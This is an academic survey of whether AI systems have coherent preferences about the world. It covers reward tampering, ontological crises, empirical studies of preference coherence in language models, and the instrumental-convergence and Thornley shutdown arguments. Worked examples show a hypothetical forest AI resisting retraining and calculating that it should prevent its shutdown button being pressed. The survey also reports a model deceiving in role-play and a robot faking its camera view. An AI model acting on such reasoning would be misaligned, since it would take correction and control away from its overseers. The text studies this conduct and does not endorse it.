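Apart from theories that require feelings, psychofunctionalism is the least favourable to the idea that AI systems have preferences. It defines desire by the role it plays in the actual workings of the human mind, so a machine that works very differently may have no desires, however it behaves.

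Most of these tests are easy to pass. Even a simple program that learns by trial and error could have desires by Stalnaker's definition. Whether or not such desires carry any moral weight, they are enough to predict whether an AI will resist a timber sale.

Stalnaker's definition also helps settle what a desire is about. Suppose a fire is heading for the eastern half of the forest, and the forest AI knows that the sensors there are broken and will report healthy trees whatever happens. Sending its only crew east would save trees without improving any report. An AI that wants living trees sends the crew anyway, while an AI that wants good reports keeps it where the sensors still work. Since the two AIs have the same beliefs, their choices must differ because of what they want. On this account of desire, an AI can therefore want things about the world as well as about its inputs.

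### Text, role-play and hidden goals

One objection is that a language model takes in and produces text, so its dispositions may be only about text. This objection is stronger against a chatbot than against an agent with tools, which can use text to act on the world, much as a human dispatcher sends crews to fires by talking over a radio.

A related view is that language models merely transmit human writing, as photocopiers and printing presses do. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, partly defend this view, arguing that even new text can inherit its meaning from what people wrote. But they think the view has trouble with novel reference, where a model uses a new name for a new thing. Inherited meaning would still be enough to make the sentence in the forest AI's file about trees. The sceptic would then have to explain why an agent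 that reliably acts on that sentence does not want what the sentence describes.

There is evidence that what a model writes about its values can differ from what it does. *Agent-ValueBench* (2026) gave four models the same items both as multiple-choice questions and as tasks to carry out in a software environment. The models showed very different values in the two settings. This is a reason not to rely on multiple-choice tests alone, but it does not show that the models lack dispositions when they act.

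The model may also be playing a character. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) discusses a test that casts a model as a secret service agent guarding documents under the White House. When the president asked whether there had been a breach, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that everything was secure, but it also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. Models in such tests almost always dropped the character when the researchers told them to stop role-playing.

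Other roles were harder to dislodge. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different AI model, they found it very difficult to convince it otherwise. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. They suspect that the plain statement changed what Gemini believed about itself.

Role-play is a serious problem for the Smallville example, because the party planner got its goal from a backstory. Perhaps the underlying model wanted nothing and was only writing the part of someone who wanted a party. One reply is that the desire belongs to the whole agent, including the backstory, rather than to the model. The planner also acted on its goal by inviting guests. If the forest AI locks out the rangers because its character would, the rangers are still locked out. The objection does show that such a desire may be fragile. If one sentence can end the role-play,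 an observer who has seen only the role-play knows little about what the system will do next.

This makes it hard to attribute goals with confidence. Smith and colleagues point out that we can often work out an agent's beliefs, desires or actions if we know the other two. We can usually assume that animals want to feed, flee, fight or mate, and infer their beliefs from what they do. But we are often unsure of both a language model's beliefs and its desires. Its beliefs also change easily with the context, and in a plain conversation there are no actions to compare with its words.

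In one example from Smith and colleagues, a user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses, says that the right answer would help to build a bioweapon, and demands a one-letter answer. Google's Gemma 3 often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. It might have been trying to deceive the user but failed to hide it, or it might have been trying to compromise between refusing and following the format instruction. Smith and colleagues think the second explanation is more likely, but say that checking this would take more work.

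Some of this uncertainty could be permanent, because several sets of beliefs and desires may predict the same behaviour equally well. Agents with tools should be easier to interpret than chatbots, since their actions can contradict their words. For the forest AI, the broken sensors would be a useful test if it did not think the fire was fictional.

### The picture in front of the camera

Even if an AI has desires, its designers may have given it an objective that is about the wrong thing. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Diamond maximizer*, asks how to build an agent that makes as much diamond as possible. He chose diamond because it has a precise physical definition as carbon atoms, each bonded to four other carbon atoms. The designers cannot simply reward the agent for seeing diamonds, because it could show its camera pictures of diamonds instead of making them.

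*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a robot with this problem. The robot moves around a grid containing diamonds and rocks, and its camera shows four squares at a time. Its reward is the number of diamonds in its latest view of a goal area. By visiting a certain square, it can add a fake diamond to its view, which stays there wherever the camera goes, like a picture taped to the lens. The robot gets the most reward by covering all four squares of its view with fake diamonds and then going to the goal area.

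In a simplified version, the robot can either push one real diamond into the goal area or tape four pictures to its lens:

| Plan | Diamonds the camera will show | Diamonds that will be in the goal area |
|---|---|---|
| Push the real diamond | 1 | 1 |
| Tape four pictures to the lens | 4 | 0 |

If the robot's objective is the number in the middle column, it tapes up the pictures even if it knows that the goal area is empty, because the objective gives it no reason to care about that.

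Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau made a general argument of this kind about a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent alter its own observations. Suppose that honest work earns an average reward of 0.6 out of a possible 1, and that the agent is 90% sure the box exists. Using the box has an expected reward of at least 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Not using it has an expected reward of at most 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.64, which assumes that honest work would earn the full reward if the box didn't exist. If honest work earns 0.6 when the box exists, the agent prefers the box once it is more than about 71% sure that it exists, and it can become surer by exploring.

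Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposes a remedy in which the agent first infers a model of its environment from its actions and observations, then calculates utility from the state of the environment according to that model. The diamond robot would now predict the right-hand column of the table. Because its model includes the pictures it taped to the lens, it predicts four diamonds on camera but none in the goal area, so it pushes the real diamond.

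Hibbard proves the point for a small example. The agent earns utility by matching a hidden variable, which it infers from two variables it can see. The three variables follow a fixed pattern, except that one of them has a 1% chance of flipping the wrong way at each step. If the agent turns on its delusion box, it can no longer see these slips. Its guesses then get worse, because after 69 steps there is about an even chance that at least one slip has happened. It therefore leaves the box off. In a world without such slips, an agent that had learned the pattern would not need to keep looking, so it would not have this reason to avoid the box. Hibbard acknowledges that his examples do not prove the result for a broad class of agents.

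An agent can use a model to judge an outcome without wanting the model itself to look a certain way, so the problem with the camera image does not simply move to the model, even though both are inside the agent. Hibbard wants his dogs to be happy, and when they are out of sight he relies on his mental picture of them resting in the kitchen. He does not want the picture for its own sake, and would avoid a delusion that made it inaccurate. Similarly, if the robot considers a plan to corrupt its own model, it can use its present model to predict that the plan would leave the goal area empty and the robot deluded.

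The method does depend on the agent's model. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) says that a utility function would ideally apply to the environment itself, but an agent can only apply it to the model it has inferred, so mistakes in the model become mistakes in the utility. A change in the model's format can also cause errors. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions* gives the example of a model that records 90% confidence in one state and 10% in another as (0.9, 0.1), and is replaced by one that records the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function written for the old format would then encourage the opposite behaviour, although nothing in the world had changed.

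### When "diamond" is no longer a basic term

When an agent adopts a better model of the world, the new model may not contain the terms that defined its goal. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of things and states that a model contains. Suppose an agent has to keep a room at a certain temperature, which its designers defined by the movement of atoms. If it adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects and may not appear, it no longer has a clear way to evaluate its plans. An agent whose goal concerns only its inputs avoids the crisis, since the inputs stay the same when the model changes, but de Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about what happens outside the agent.

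His solution is to translate each state of the new model into states of the old one and then apply the old utility function. In his example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It then discovers that there are five. A program searches for the translation that lets each model best predict what the other would predict:

| Position in the new model | Position in the old model | Utility |
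|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 |

The agent still goes to the right-hand end, as most people would expect. But if it had originally wanted to stand in position 2, the translation would give the new position 3 a utility of about a half. The agent's original goal doesn't determine whether that is correct. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc, and it takes too much computation for large models.

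Yudkowsky's *Ontology identification* describes what could happen without any translation. In its example, the designers of a diamond maximiser know about atoms but not about nuclei, and the AI can only consider universes in which carbon atoms are basic objects. When experiments reveal nuclear physics, the AI's simplest available explanation is that a giant computer made of basic atoms is simulating nuclear physics and controlling the AI's camera. The AI then tries to make diamonds in the universe that contains this computer, and its behaviour in ours is hard to predict.

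We would want the agent to decide that a carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons, along with its electrons, and carry on. Yudkowsky says nobody has a formula for this step. It also involves a choice about values, because the agent has to decide whether carbon-14, which has two extra neutrons, counts as carbon. The agent could ask its programmers, but it may also define "programmer" in terms of basic carbon atoms. He expects such problems to arise long before an AI discovers new physics, because an AI may find a more efficient way to represent diamonds.

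The AI safety researcher John Wentworth describes a similar difficulty between two minds in *The Pointers Problem*. People care about things that they infer rather than observe, such as trees or the happiness of strangers, and they want these things to be real, not merely to believe in them. An AI that tries to help has to find what these concepts correspond to in the world. If it uses people's own model of the world, it inherits their mistakes, but a better model may not contain the things they care about. For example, someone might want ghosts to be happy, but a better model would have no ghosts in it.

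Learning from people's choices does not remove the difficulty. Wentworth imagines an AI that asks people to rank possible worlds based on pictures of them. People rank worlds low when the pictures include news of mass graves, but fail to notice the killings in worlds where the news does not cover them. The AI may conclude that people want mass killings to stay out of the news.

Wentworth writes that it is a "type error" to talk about his values being satisfied outside his model of the world. This is the closest any of these writers comes to calling outcome preferences incoherent. The description fits the wish about ghosts, but Wentworth thinks that "tree" refers to a real pattern, which even an alien with a very different model could recognise. Even the wish about ghosts rests only on a mistake about what exists, and it need not involve circular preferences or violate any of the four axioms.

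An ontological crisis does not make preferences incoherent either. De Blanc's agent has a utility function over four positions, and after its discovery it has no utilities for the new positions until it can translate between the old and the new. Its preferences are incomplete rather than contradictory. People's preferences have survived many such changes. People wanted diamonds before anyone knew that diamonds were carbon, and still wanted them after physicists discovered the nucleus.

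These problems make outcome preferences hard to specify and sometimes reveal that a preference was never fully specific. A grove of aspens can be a single organism with thousands of stems. If the forest AI's goal is to keep as many trees alive as possible, the goal does not determine whether cutting down half the stems destroys thousands of trees or none. A forester would settle this by asking why the service wanted to protect the trees, and the AI would also need to know the reason.

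## How coherent the preferences of current language models are

Researchers can test whether a language model has coherent preferences about the world by offering it pairs of outcomes and checking whether its choices are consistent with one another. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) did this on a large scale in *Utility Engineering*. They found that larger models chose more consistently, and concluded that value systems had emerged in them. Several studies from 2026 challenge that conclusion, mostly by changing aspects of the options or setting that the original experiment held fixed.

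### Fitting a utility function to noisy choices

Mazeika and colleagues collected 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "Global poverty rates decline by 10%" and "You receive a kayak". They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time, asked "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked most questions ten times, and swapped the order of the options so that a habit of answering "A" would cancel out. Since 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, a program picked which to ask about, favouring outcomes that seemed close in value or had come up in few questions.

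A model often gives different answers when it gets the same question twice, so no fixed utilities can match all its choices. Mazeika and colleagues therefore used a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of each outcome as a random draw from a bell curve with its own mean (μ) and spread (σ). For each question, the language model behaves as if it drew a utility for both options and picked the higher one. The probability that it picks x over y is

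P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

Suppose that saving the oaks has a mean utility of 1.0 and a spread of 0.6, and saving the beetles has a mean of 0.4 and a spread of 0.8. The means differ by 0.6 and the square root of 0.6² + 0.8² is 1, so the model should pick the oaks Φ(0.6) = 73% of the time. If a new visitor centre has a mean of −0.6 and a spread of 0.8, the model should pick the oaks over it Φ(1.6) = 95% of the time. A computer adjusts the means and spreads until the predicted percentages are as close as possible to the observed ones. A good fit is not guaranteed, because the same two numbers for each outcome must account for its comparisons with many others.

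Mazeika and colleagues call preferences coherent if they are complete and transitive, which is weaker than satisfying all four axioms. By this standard, coherence rose with the size and ability of the models:

- Larger models were more decisive, meaning that they more often picked the same outcome however the question was put.
- In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle like the pizza diner's. A model that tossed a coin for each pair would produce a cycle in a quarter of triples.
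- The fitted utilities predicted the choices of larger models more accurately.
- When the options included gambles, the utility that larger models gave to a gamble was closer to the expected utility of its possible results.

Researchers can also use the fitted utilities to calculate exchange rates between outcomes. OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o chose as if one life in Japan were worth about ten in the United States, though it might deny any such preference if asked directly. Larger models gave lower utility to futures in which their own preferences had changed a lot. Mazeika and colleagues note that this doesn't show current models resist such changes.

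Decisiveness is an imperfect sign of completeness. When GPT-4o had no clear favourite, it tended to answer "A" in both orders, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference when the format doesn't allow it, and the utilities fitted better when they counted such cases as even splits. But a model that had no ranking of the two options might answer in the same way. Slightly improving one option, as with the extra sapling, would help to distinguish indifference from the lack of a ranking.

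### Making an option better by steps

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested models with improvements of this kind. They reasoned that a model that prefers A to B should also prefer an improved version of A to B. They took outcomes from *Utility Engineering*, found a property in each that made it more or less desirable, and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse versions and three better ones, which formed a seven-step ladder with the original. GPT-5.5 checked the ladders, and the researchers kept the 100 out of 146 that passed every check. In one check, GPT-5.5 had to put all seven steps in the right order.

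They then compared every step with the same 30 statements from outside the ladder, asking each question 20 times. This gave them 3,000 curves for each model, where a curve shows how often the model picked each step of one ladder over one outside statement. A curve passes the monotonicity test if it never falls from one step to the next. Ajayi and colleagues give these two examples:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 | Step 7 |
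|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | 10% | 20% | 35% | 50% | 65% | 75% | 90% |
| Fails | 10% | 20% | 35% | 50% | 48% | 75% | 90% |

The lower curve fails because the model picks step 5 less often than step 4, although step 5 is better.

On average, 59.5% of curves passed across the 16 model configurations in the study. The three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did much better when they could reason, which means writing out their thinking before they answered:

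| Model | Curves that passed without reasoning | Curves that passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Coherence did not rise steadily with size. GPT-5.4 Mini scored higher than the full GPT-5.4 in both conditions, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, scored 60.0% without reasoning. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of size, because developers often train small models to imitate larger ones, and Ajayi and colleagues suggest that this training might itself make a model more coherent. Reasoning did not always help. GLM-4.5's score fell from 79.5% to 70.7% when it reasoned.

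When comparing two steps of the same ladder, the models picked the better one 97.3% of the time on average, so the failures don't come from confusion about which step is better. A model may rank step 5 above step 4 when it sees them side by side, but favor step 5 less than step 4 when it compares each of them with something else.

How bad this is depends on how far the curves fall, which the headline score doesn't measure. Each curve summarises 140 answers, and a single different answer can make it fail. Even a large fall may not mean that the preference has reversed. If a model picks step 4 in both orders, but picks step 5 only when it comes first, the curve drops from 100% to 50%. Mazeika and colleagues would interpret this as indifference, not as a preference for the outside statement. The models clearly respond to the steps. If seven different percentages came in random order, only one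 curve in 5,040 would pass. For about 95% of ladders, knowing the step also helped to predict choices that the researchers had held back.

The test is also lenient because a flat curve passes. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score, 80.1%, and its average curve was notably flat. A flat curve is reasonable if the outside statement is much better or much worse than every step, because the same option then wins at every step. But a flat curve near 50% could indicate a gap in the model's preferences, so a high score does not show that those preferences are complete.

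The results also varied by subject. With reasoning, 89% of curves passed on ladders about life and species, compared with 39% on ladders about personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models may be reproducing disagreements in their training text, since people argue more about freedom than about whether it is good to save lives. The size of the difference is uncertain because these categories contained only four and three ladders, respectively.

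### One ranking or several

A model may also answer inconsistently because it has several rankings and uses different ones for different questions. Suppose that a model picks A over B 60% of the time and B over C 84% of the time. If its choices come from a single scale, with the same amount of noise for every item, A is even further above C than B is, so the model should pick A over C at least 84% of the time. This requirement is called strong stochastic transitivity. It says that if a model picks A over B and B over C at least half the time each, it must pick A over C at least as often as the higher of those two rates. If the model picks A over C only 69% of the time, it violates the requirement by 15 percentage points, even though it still usually picks A and its preferences don't form a cycle.

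In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) looked for such violations in seven models that anyone can download. The models had to choose the funnier of two jokes, the person a runaway car should hit, the larger of two American cities, and the radioactive isotope with the longer half-life. Each task had 50 items. The researchers varied the wording of the questions and the order and labels of the options.

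Some violations will appear by chance in any limited set of answers. To estimate what chance alone would produce, Chawla and colleagues scored each item by how often it won on average, and assumed that the chance of one item beating another depends only on the difference between their scores. They fitted the best such rule to each model's answers and used it to generate 1,000 artificial sets of answers. In nearly all cases, the real answers contained larger violations than the artificial ones. The excess remained among questions with the same wording and order. They concluded that a single ranking plus noise could not explain the choices.

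This conclusion is too strong, because it assumes that the noise is the same for every item. The percentages in the example above could come from a single Thurstonian utility function:

| Item | Mean utility | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| C | 0 | 0.4 |

A's large spread brings all its comparisons closer to a coin toss, so A beats C less often than B does, even though A has a higher mean than B. The model in *Utility Engineering* lets the spread differ between outcomes, so violations of strong stochastic transitivity do not by themselves refute it.

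Cycles are better evidence, because in a Thurstonian model the outcome with the higher mean always wins more than half the time. In an example from Chawla and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. No single set of mean utilities produces that pattern.

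Their alternative works like the board of directors whose majority votes formed a cycle. For each question, the model draws one of several rankings, each with its own probability, and chooses by that ranking with some noise. If it drew the rankings of Alice, Bob and Carol equally often, it would prefer X to Y two-thirds of the time, and likewise Y to Z and Z to X, even though each ranking is transitive.

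To test this idea, Chawla and colleagues set aside a fifth of the pairs, fitted their model to the answers for the rest, and used it to predict the answers for the pairs they had set aside. They repeated this for each fifth. In most cases, a mixture of up to five rankings did at least as well as a single ranking. The mixture helped most with the runaway car and the half-lives, and made little or no difference for jokes and city populations.

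The better predictions don't establish that the models contain several systems of values. When DeepSeek-R1 14B compared 50 cities by population, rankings with a combined weight of 41% put Denver third, while the most heavily weighted ranking put it 41st. The model presumably had muddled information about Denver, and some of its moral answers could reflect similar confusion. The mixture also leaves some inconsistency unexplained. One ranking was enough to describe the answers of Gemma 4 31B, a Google model, about the runaway car, but its answers still violated strong stochastic transitivity more than the noise test allowed. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that noise affecting several comparisons together could look like a mixture, and that nobody has yet checked their rankings against the models' internal workings.

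### Simple choices and changed settings

Models look much more coherent when they have a simple standard to apply. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) gave twelve models choices between investment portfolios, stating only each portfolio's expected return and risk. No model preferred a portfolio with both a lower return and a higher risk than the alternative. On a scale where 1 is perfect, eleven of the twelve scored at least 0.957 for transitivity, and Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.857. All twelve avoided risk to some extent.

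The models did worse when Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio that was plainly inferior to one of the others. Under the independence of irrelevant alternatives, this should not affect how strongly a model favours one of the original two, but it often did. (The independence axiom is a different requirement, about mixing gambles.) Scores for ignoring the extra option ranged from 0.122 for Gemma 4 31B to 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B. The strength of the models' preferences changed but their order mostly did not, so the extra option would alter a decision mainly when a model favoured the original two almost equally.

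In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and found that models complied with them more often when they reasoned first. This agrees with the GPT-5.4 results on the ladders. Reasoning may allow a model to apply one standard throughout, such as calculating the expected payoff, and so depend less on the wording than it would in a quick answer.

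The setting of a question can also change what a model seems to value. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models choose between outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and with no such task. The broad order of the outcomes stayed much the same, but the exchange rates between them shifted by a median factor of 2.47. If a model writing a news article treated one life in one region as worth two in another, a typical shift would make that nearly five, or less than one, in a Reddit post. Rewording the question had far less effect.

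Mazeika and colleagues had also placed their questions inside long records of software engineering work, and found the measured utilities very stable. This is compatible with what Trhlik and colleagues found, because the software work was unrelated to the questions, whereas the news article or Reddit post could prompt the model to choose as a particular kind of writer would. Some of the variation that Trhlik and colleagues found may therefore come from the model fitting its answer to the audience. Even so, a developer who measured a model's exchange rates using questions without any context would not know which rates the model would use in practice.

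### Whether the preferences guide behaviour

A model could give completely consistent answers about outcomes and do nothing to bring them about. *Utility Engineering* supplements choices between A and B with open-ended questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire at a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. This shows that the utilities are not confined to one question format, but naming a painting is still only an answer, so the result doesn't show that a model would act on its preferences.

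Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models work harder for outcomes they rank highly. They first fitted utilities for seven models, and these utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices they had held back. They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations, and told it that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its work won a competition. The model had ranked some of these outcomes highly, such as saving the lives of a group it favoured, and others low. Three AI judges compared the results without knowing which outcome was at stake.

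Work for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons that had a winner, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models were capable of better work, since when Zhou and Ackerman added a plea for good work to the instructions, the result beat work done without the plea 76.8% of the time. What the sponsor would fund also affected the models' work. Work for a harmful cause beat work for no cause only 40.5% of the time.

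So a ranking that predicts nearly all of a model's answers may have no effect on how well the model writes. One possible reason is that developers train models to do good work for every user, much as a good nurse gives every patient the same care regardless of private feelings. The models may also have doubted that the sponsor existed. Their preferences could still affect other behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman report that, in an earlier study by Slama and colleagues, models gave advice about donations that matched their preferences and refused requests in line with them, while the effects on task performance were mixed or absent.

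Other researchers have studied choices that affect what the model itself does. *Agent-ValueBench* compared models' answers with their actions, and *Mind the Gap* (2026) describes a wider move from asking models about their values to observing what they choose in detailed scenarios. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), twenty leading models from ten companies had to perform the tasks they picked. The models had similar tastes. They liked explaining concepts and answering well-written questions, and disliked obscenity. These preferences between activities are closer to process preferences than to preferences about how the world ends up.

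A model's answers to questions about its preferences can be a poor guide to how it plays games against others. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used such questions to estimate how much models cared about others and about the environment, then compared the estimates with the models' moves in strategic games. The models favoured their own payoff more strongly than the estimates predicted. They may have cared less about others than their answers suggested, or they may have played badly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of research on AI agents, describes models that can say that taking turns would solve a coordination problem but fail to take turns when they play. An observer who saw only the moves might conclude that such a model did not want to cooperate.

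### From answers to goals

These studies measure something narrower than the outcome preferences that worry AI safety researchers. Many of the 500 outcomes are not purely about the state of the world. "You spend 3 hours creating an infographic on the history of mathematics" describes what the model itself does, and a model that picks it might prefer the activity or the finished infographic. Even when the outcomes concern global poverty, the model is only choosing between sentences. Researchers would have to find that a model uses its tools to reduce poverty, and changes its plan when the first attempt fails, to show that it prefers less poverty in the sense that matters for human control.

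Mazeika and colleagues found that they could predict a model's fitted utilities from its internal activity, with more success in larger models. This makes it less likely that the rankings are just an artefact of the questions. But a model needs some representation of how good an outcome is to answer such questions, and it could have that representation without acting on it.

The results are also a weak test of the argument that capable agents are pushed towards coherence because incoherence wastes resources, since a model that contradicts itself in a survey loses nothing. Developers do penalise a coding agent that keeps undoing its own work, so we should expect training to remove contradictions from the tasks that developers reward, and possibly leave them in questions about kayaks and religions. If larger models still answer such questions more consistently, it may be because they better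 understand what people generally consider good. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of larger models were more alike, and suggest that overlap in their training text was a driving factor.

For the same reason, an AI with inconsistent answers could still pursue a stable goal within one task. The forest AI might value the beetles above the oaks when it writes a news article, and reverse that ranking when it writes a Reddit post. If the forestry service tells it to protect the oaks, it could still do so steadily for months, because its instructions, records and earlier plans all include that goal. None of the experiments above followed a model's goal through a long task with real resources. Researchers could do this by giving an agent a budget, offering it trades, introducing setbacks, and recording whether it pays to reverse its own decisions and whether it returns to its goal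 after an interruption.

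## Why an agent with outcome preferences may resist correction

Suppose the forest AI wants the trees to be standing in fifty years, and the forestry service decides to retrain it to accept the timber sale. The AI can predict that, once retrained, it would let the eastern half be cut down, and that if it were switched off, it could no longer protect the trees. It therefore has a reason to prevent both retraining and shutdown, even if it places no value on its own existence. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, quotes "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", the AI researcher Stuart Russell's short version of this point.

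One of the two main arguments for human control generalises from cases like this:

1. An agent has a better chance of bringing about most of the outcomes it could want if it keeps running with its goals unchanged.
2. A capable agent will notice this and act on it.
3. So a capable agent with the wrong outcome preferences will try to stop people from correcting it.
4. If it is capable enough, it will succeed. People must therefore secure control before they deploy such an agent, because they may be unable to do so once they find out what it wants.

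Whether an agent with such preferences resists shutdown depends on what it knows and can do. Thornley gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, which does not know that people could shut it down and could not stop them if it did. MuZero shuts down when people want it to, whatever its preferences. That may not be true of an agent that understands its situation and has a web browser, a robot body or a way to talk to people.

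An agent with the right outcome preferences would have the same reason to keep running as an agent with the wrong ones. But people cannot yet reliably tell which preferences an AI has, so they would need to be able to correct both kinds of agent.

### Means that suit many ends

Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) defends two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that sufficiently intelligent agents with very different final goals will pursue some of the same means. These include staying in existence, keeping their goals, thinking better, improving technology and acquiring resources. Shutdown would end an agent's existence and retraining would change its goals, so an agent pursuing these means may resist both.

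In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow points out that Bostrom moves from claiming that something would be useful to an agent to claiming that the agent is likely to pursue it. A billion dollars would help Gallow achieve many things, but Gallow does not try to become a billionaire, because the attempt would take too much time and might fail. Similarly, an AI that only wants to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to hoard resources or invent new technology, since doing so would delay the delivery.

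Some people reply that a superintelligent AI could get these things at little cost. Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent does not want, so to say that the costs will be low is already to assume something about the AI's desires. The orthogonality thesis is supposed to give us reason to avoid such assumptions.

The milk example weakens the case for self-preservation less than the case for the other goals on Bostrom's list. The AI does not need a fortune to deliver the milk, but it does need to keep running until the milk is delivered. After that, it has no reason to keep running. The further into the future an agent's preferences extend, therefore, the longer it has a reason to resist shutdown.

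Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, to find out whether rationality alone favours any of Bostrom's means. Sia is biased towards choices that leave less to chance, that preserve her desires, or that give her more options later. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, because a future in which Sia exists is no more likely to please her than one in which she doesn't.

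Being shut down leaves an agent with no later options, however, so Sia's bias towards having more options matters here. Suppose that shutdown leads to one outcome, while staying on would let Sia choose between two others. If the values she assigns to the three outcomes are random and independent, each is equally likely to be her favourite, so there is a two-in-three chance that she can reach her favourite only by staying on. Gallow accepts that a bias towards options can overlap with a bias towards survival in particular decisions, and a decision about shutdown seems a clear case. But a two-in-three chance is far from the near-certainty that some writers express, and Gallow concludes that such biases give at best weak support to the claim that superintelligence leads to catastrophe by default.

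Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that an AI's desires are chosen at random, but notes that an AI trained for a task may well be more likely to want to do that task than to want any particular alternative. This makes the forest AI less alien but no easier to correct, because an AI that has learned to want healthy trees has a clearer reason to resist the timber sale than one with random desires.

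Researchers also disagree about whether a rational agent must preserve its goals. Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality, which means taking suitable means to one's ends, does not require it. Even if they are right, an agent that judges possible futures by its present goals will often prefer to keep those goals. The forest AI, for example, may prefer to keep caring about trees because it expects fewer to survive if it stops, even if it doesn't think stopping would be irrational.

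Thorstad raises a different problem, that an agent may want many things at once. Staying on might help the forest AI save trees but also frustrate its wish to respect the service's decisions. The first step of the argument therefore has to cover everything an agent wants, weighted by how much it wants each thing. The step is even harder to defend when continuing would cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential), because such an event would frustrate many goals an AI might have.

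### Thornley's shutdown theorem

Thornley replaces the claim about most goals with a theorem about any agent that meets certain conditions. The agent has a shutdown button and can do one of three things. It can try to stop people from pressing the button (Prevent), leave the button alone (Leave), or try to bring about a press (Thornley calls this Cause, and Thorstad calls it Press). Its choice affects the probability of a press and nothing else about what follows. The six conditions are:

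- Option Set Independence: the agent's preference between two lotteries does not depend on which other lotteries are available.
- Backward Induction: the agent predicts what it would do at the next step, and uses these predictions to work out what its present actions would lead to.
- Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation: the agent is indifferent between two trajectories if the only difference between them is what it did about the button.
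- Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries: if the agent is indifferent between two prospects, it does not mind when probability moves from one to the other.
- Transitivity: the von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom of the same name.
- Better Chances: the agent prefers X to Y if and only if it prefers a higher chance of X, with Y as the alternative, to a lower chance.

Thornley proves that such an agent will reliably choose Prevent if it prefers what it expects to happen without a press, and Press if it prefers what it expects to happen after one.

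The proof first uses the two indifference conditions and transitivity to show that the agent cares only whether it shuts down, not which action led to a press or no press. The agent can then treat the three actions as gambles between shutting down and running on, by Backward Induction. It picks the gamble most likely to give the outcome it prefers, by Better Chances.

Suppose that continuing to run is worth 10 to the forest AI, and that being shut down is worth 4 because the rangers would save some of the trees without its help. The probability that the shutdown button is pressed is 0.1 if the AI chooses Prevent, 0.5 if it chooses Leave and 0.9 if it chooses Press.

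| Action | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Prevent | 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.4 |
| Leave | 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 7.0 |
| Press | 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 10 = 4.6 |

The AI chooses Prevent. If the values were reversed, with shutdown worth 10 and continuing to run worth 4, it would choose Press, which would then have an expected value of 9.4.

The theorem applies even when the preference is weak. If continuing to run were worth 4.1 instead of 10, Prevent would score 4.09 and Leave 4.05, so the AI would still interfere with the button. In practice, interference usually takes time and resources. If that lowered Prevent's score by 0.05 here, the AI would leave the button alone.

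Thornley also proves that the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up now to avoid being shut down. Suppose an agent's goal is to discover facts. It can either discover 50 facts now and then shut down, or spend its time now preventing shutdown and discover 101 facts later. An agent patient enough to be useful for long projects will often choose the 101 facts.

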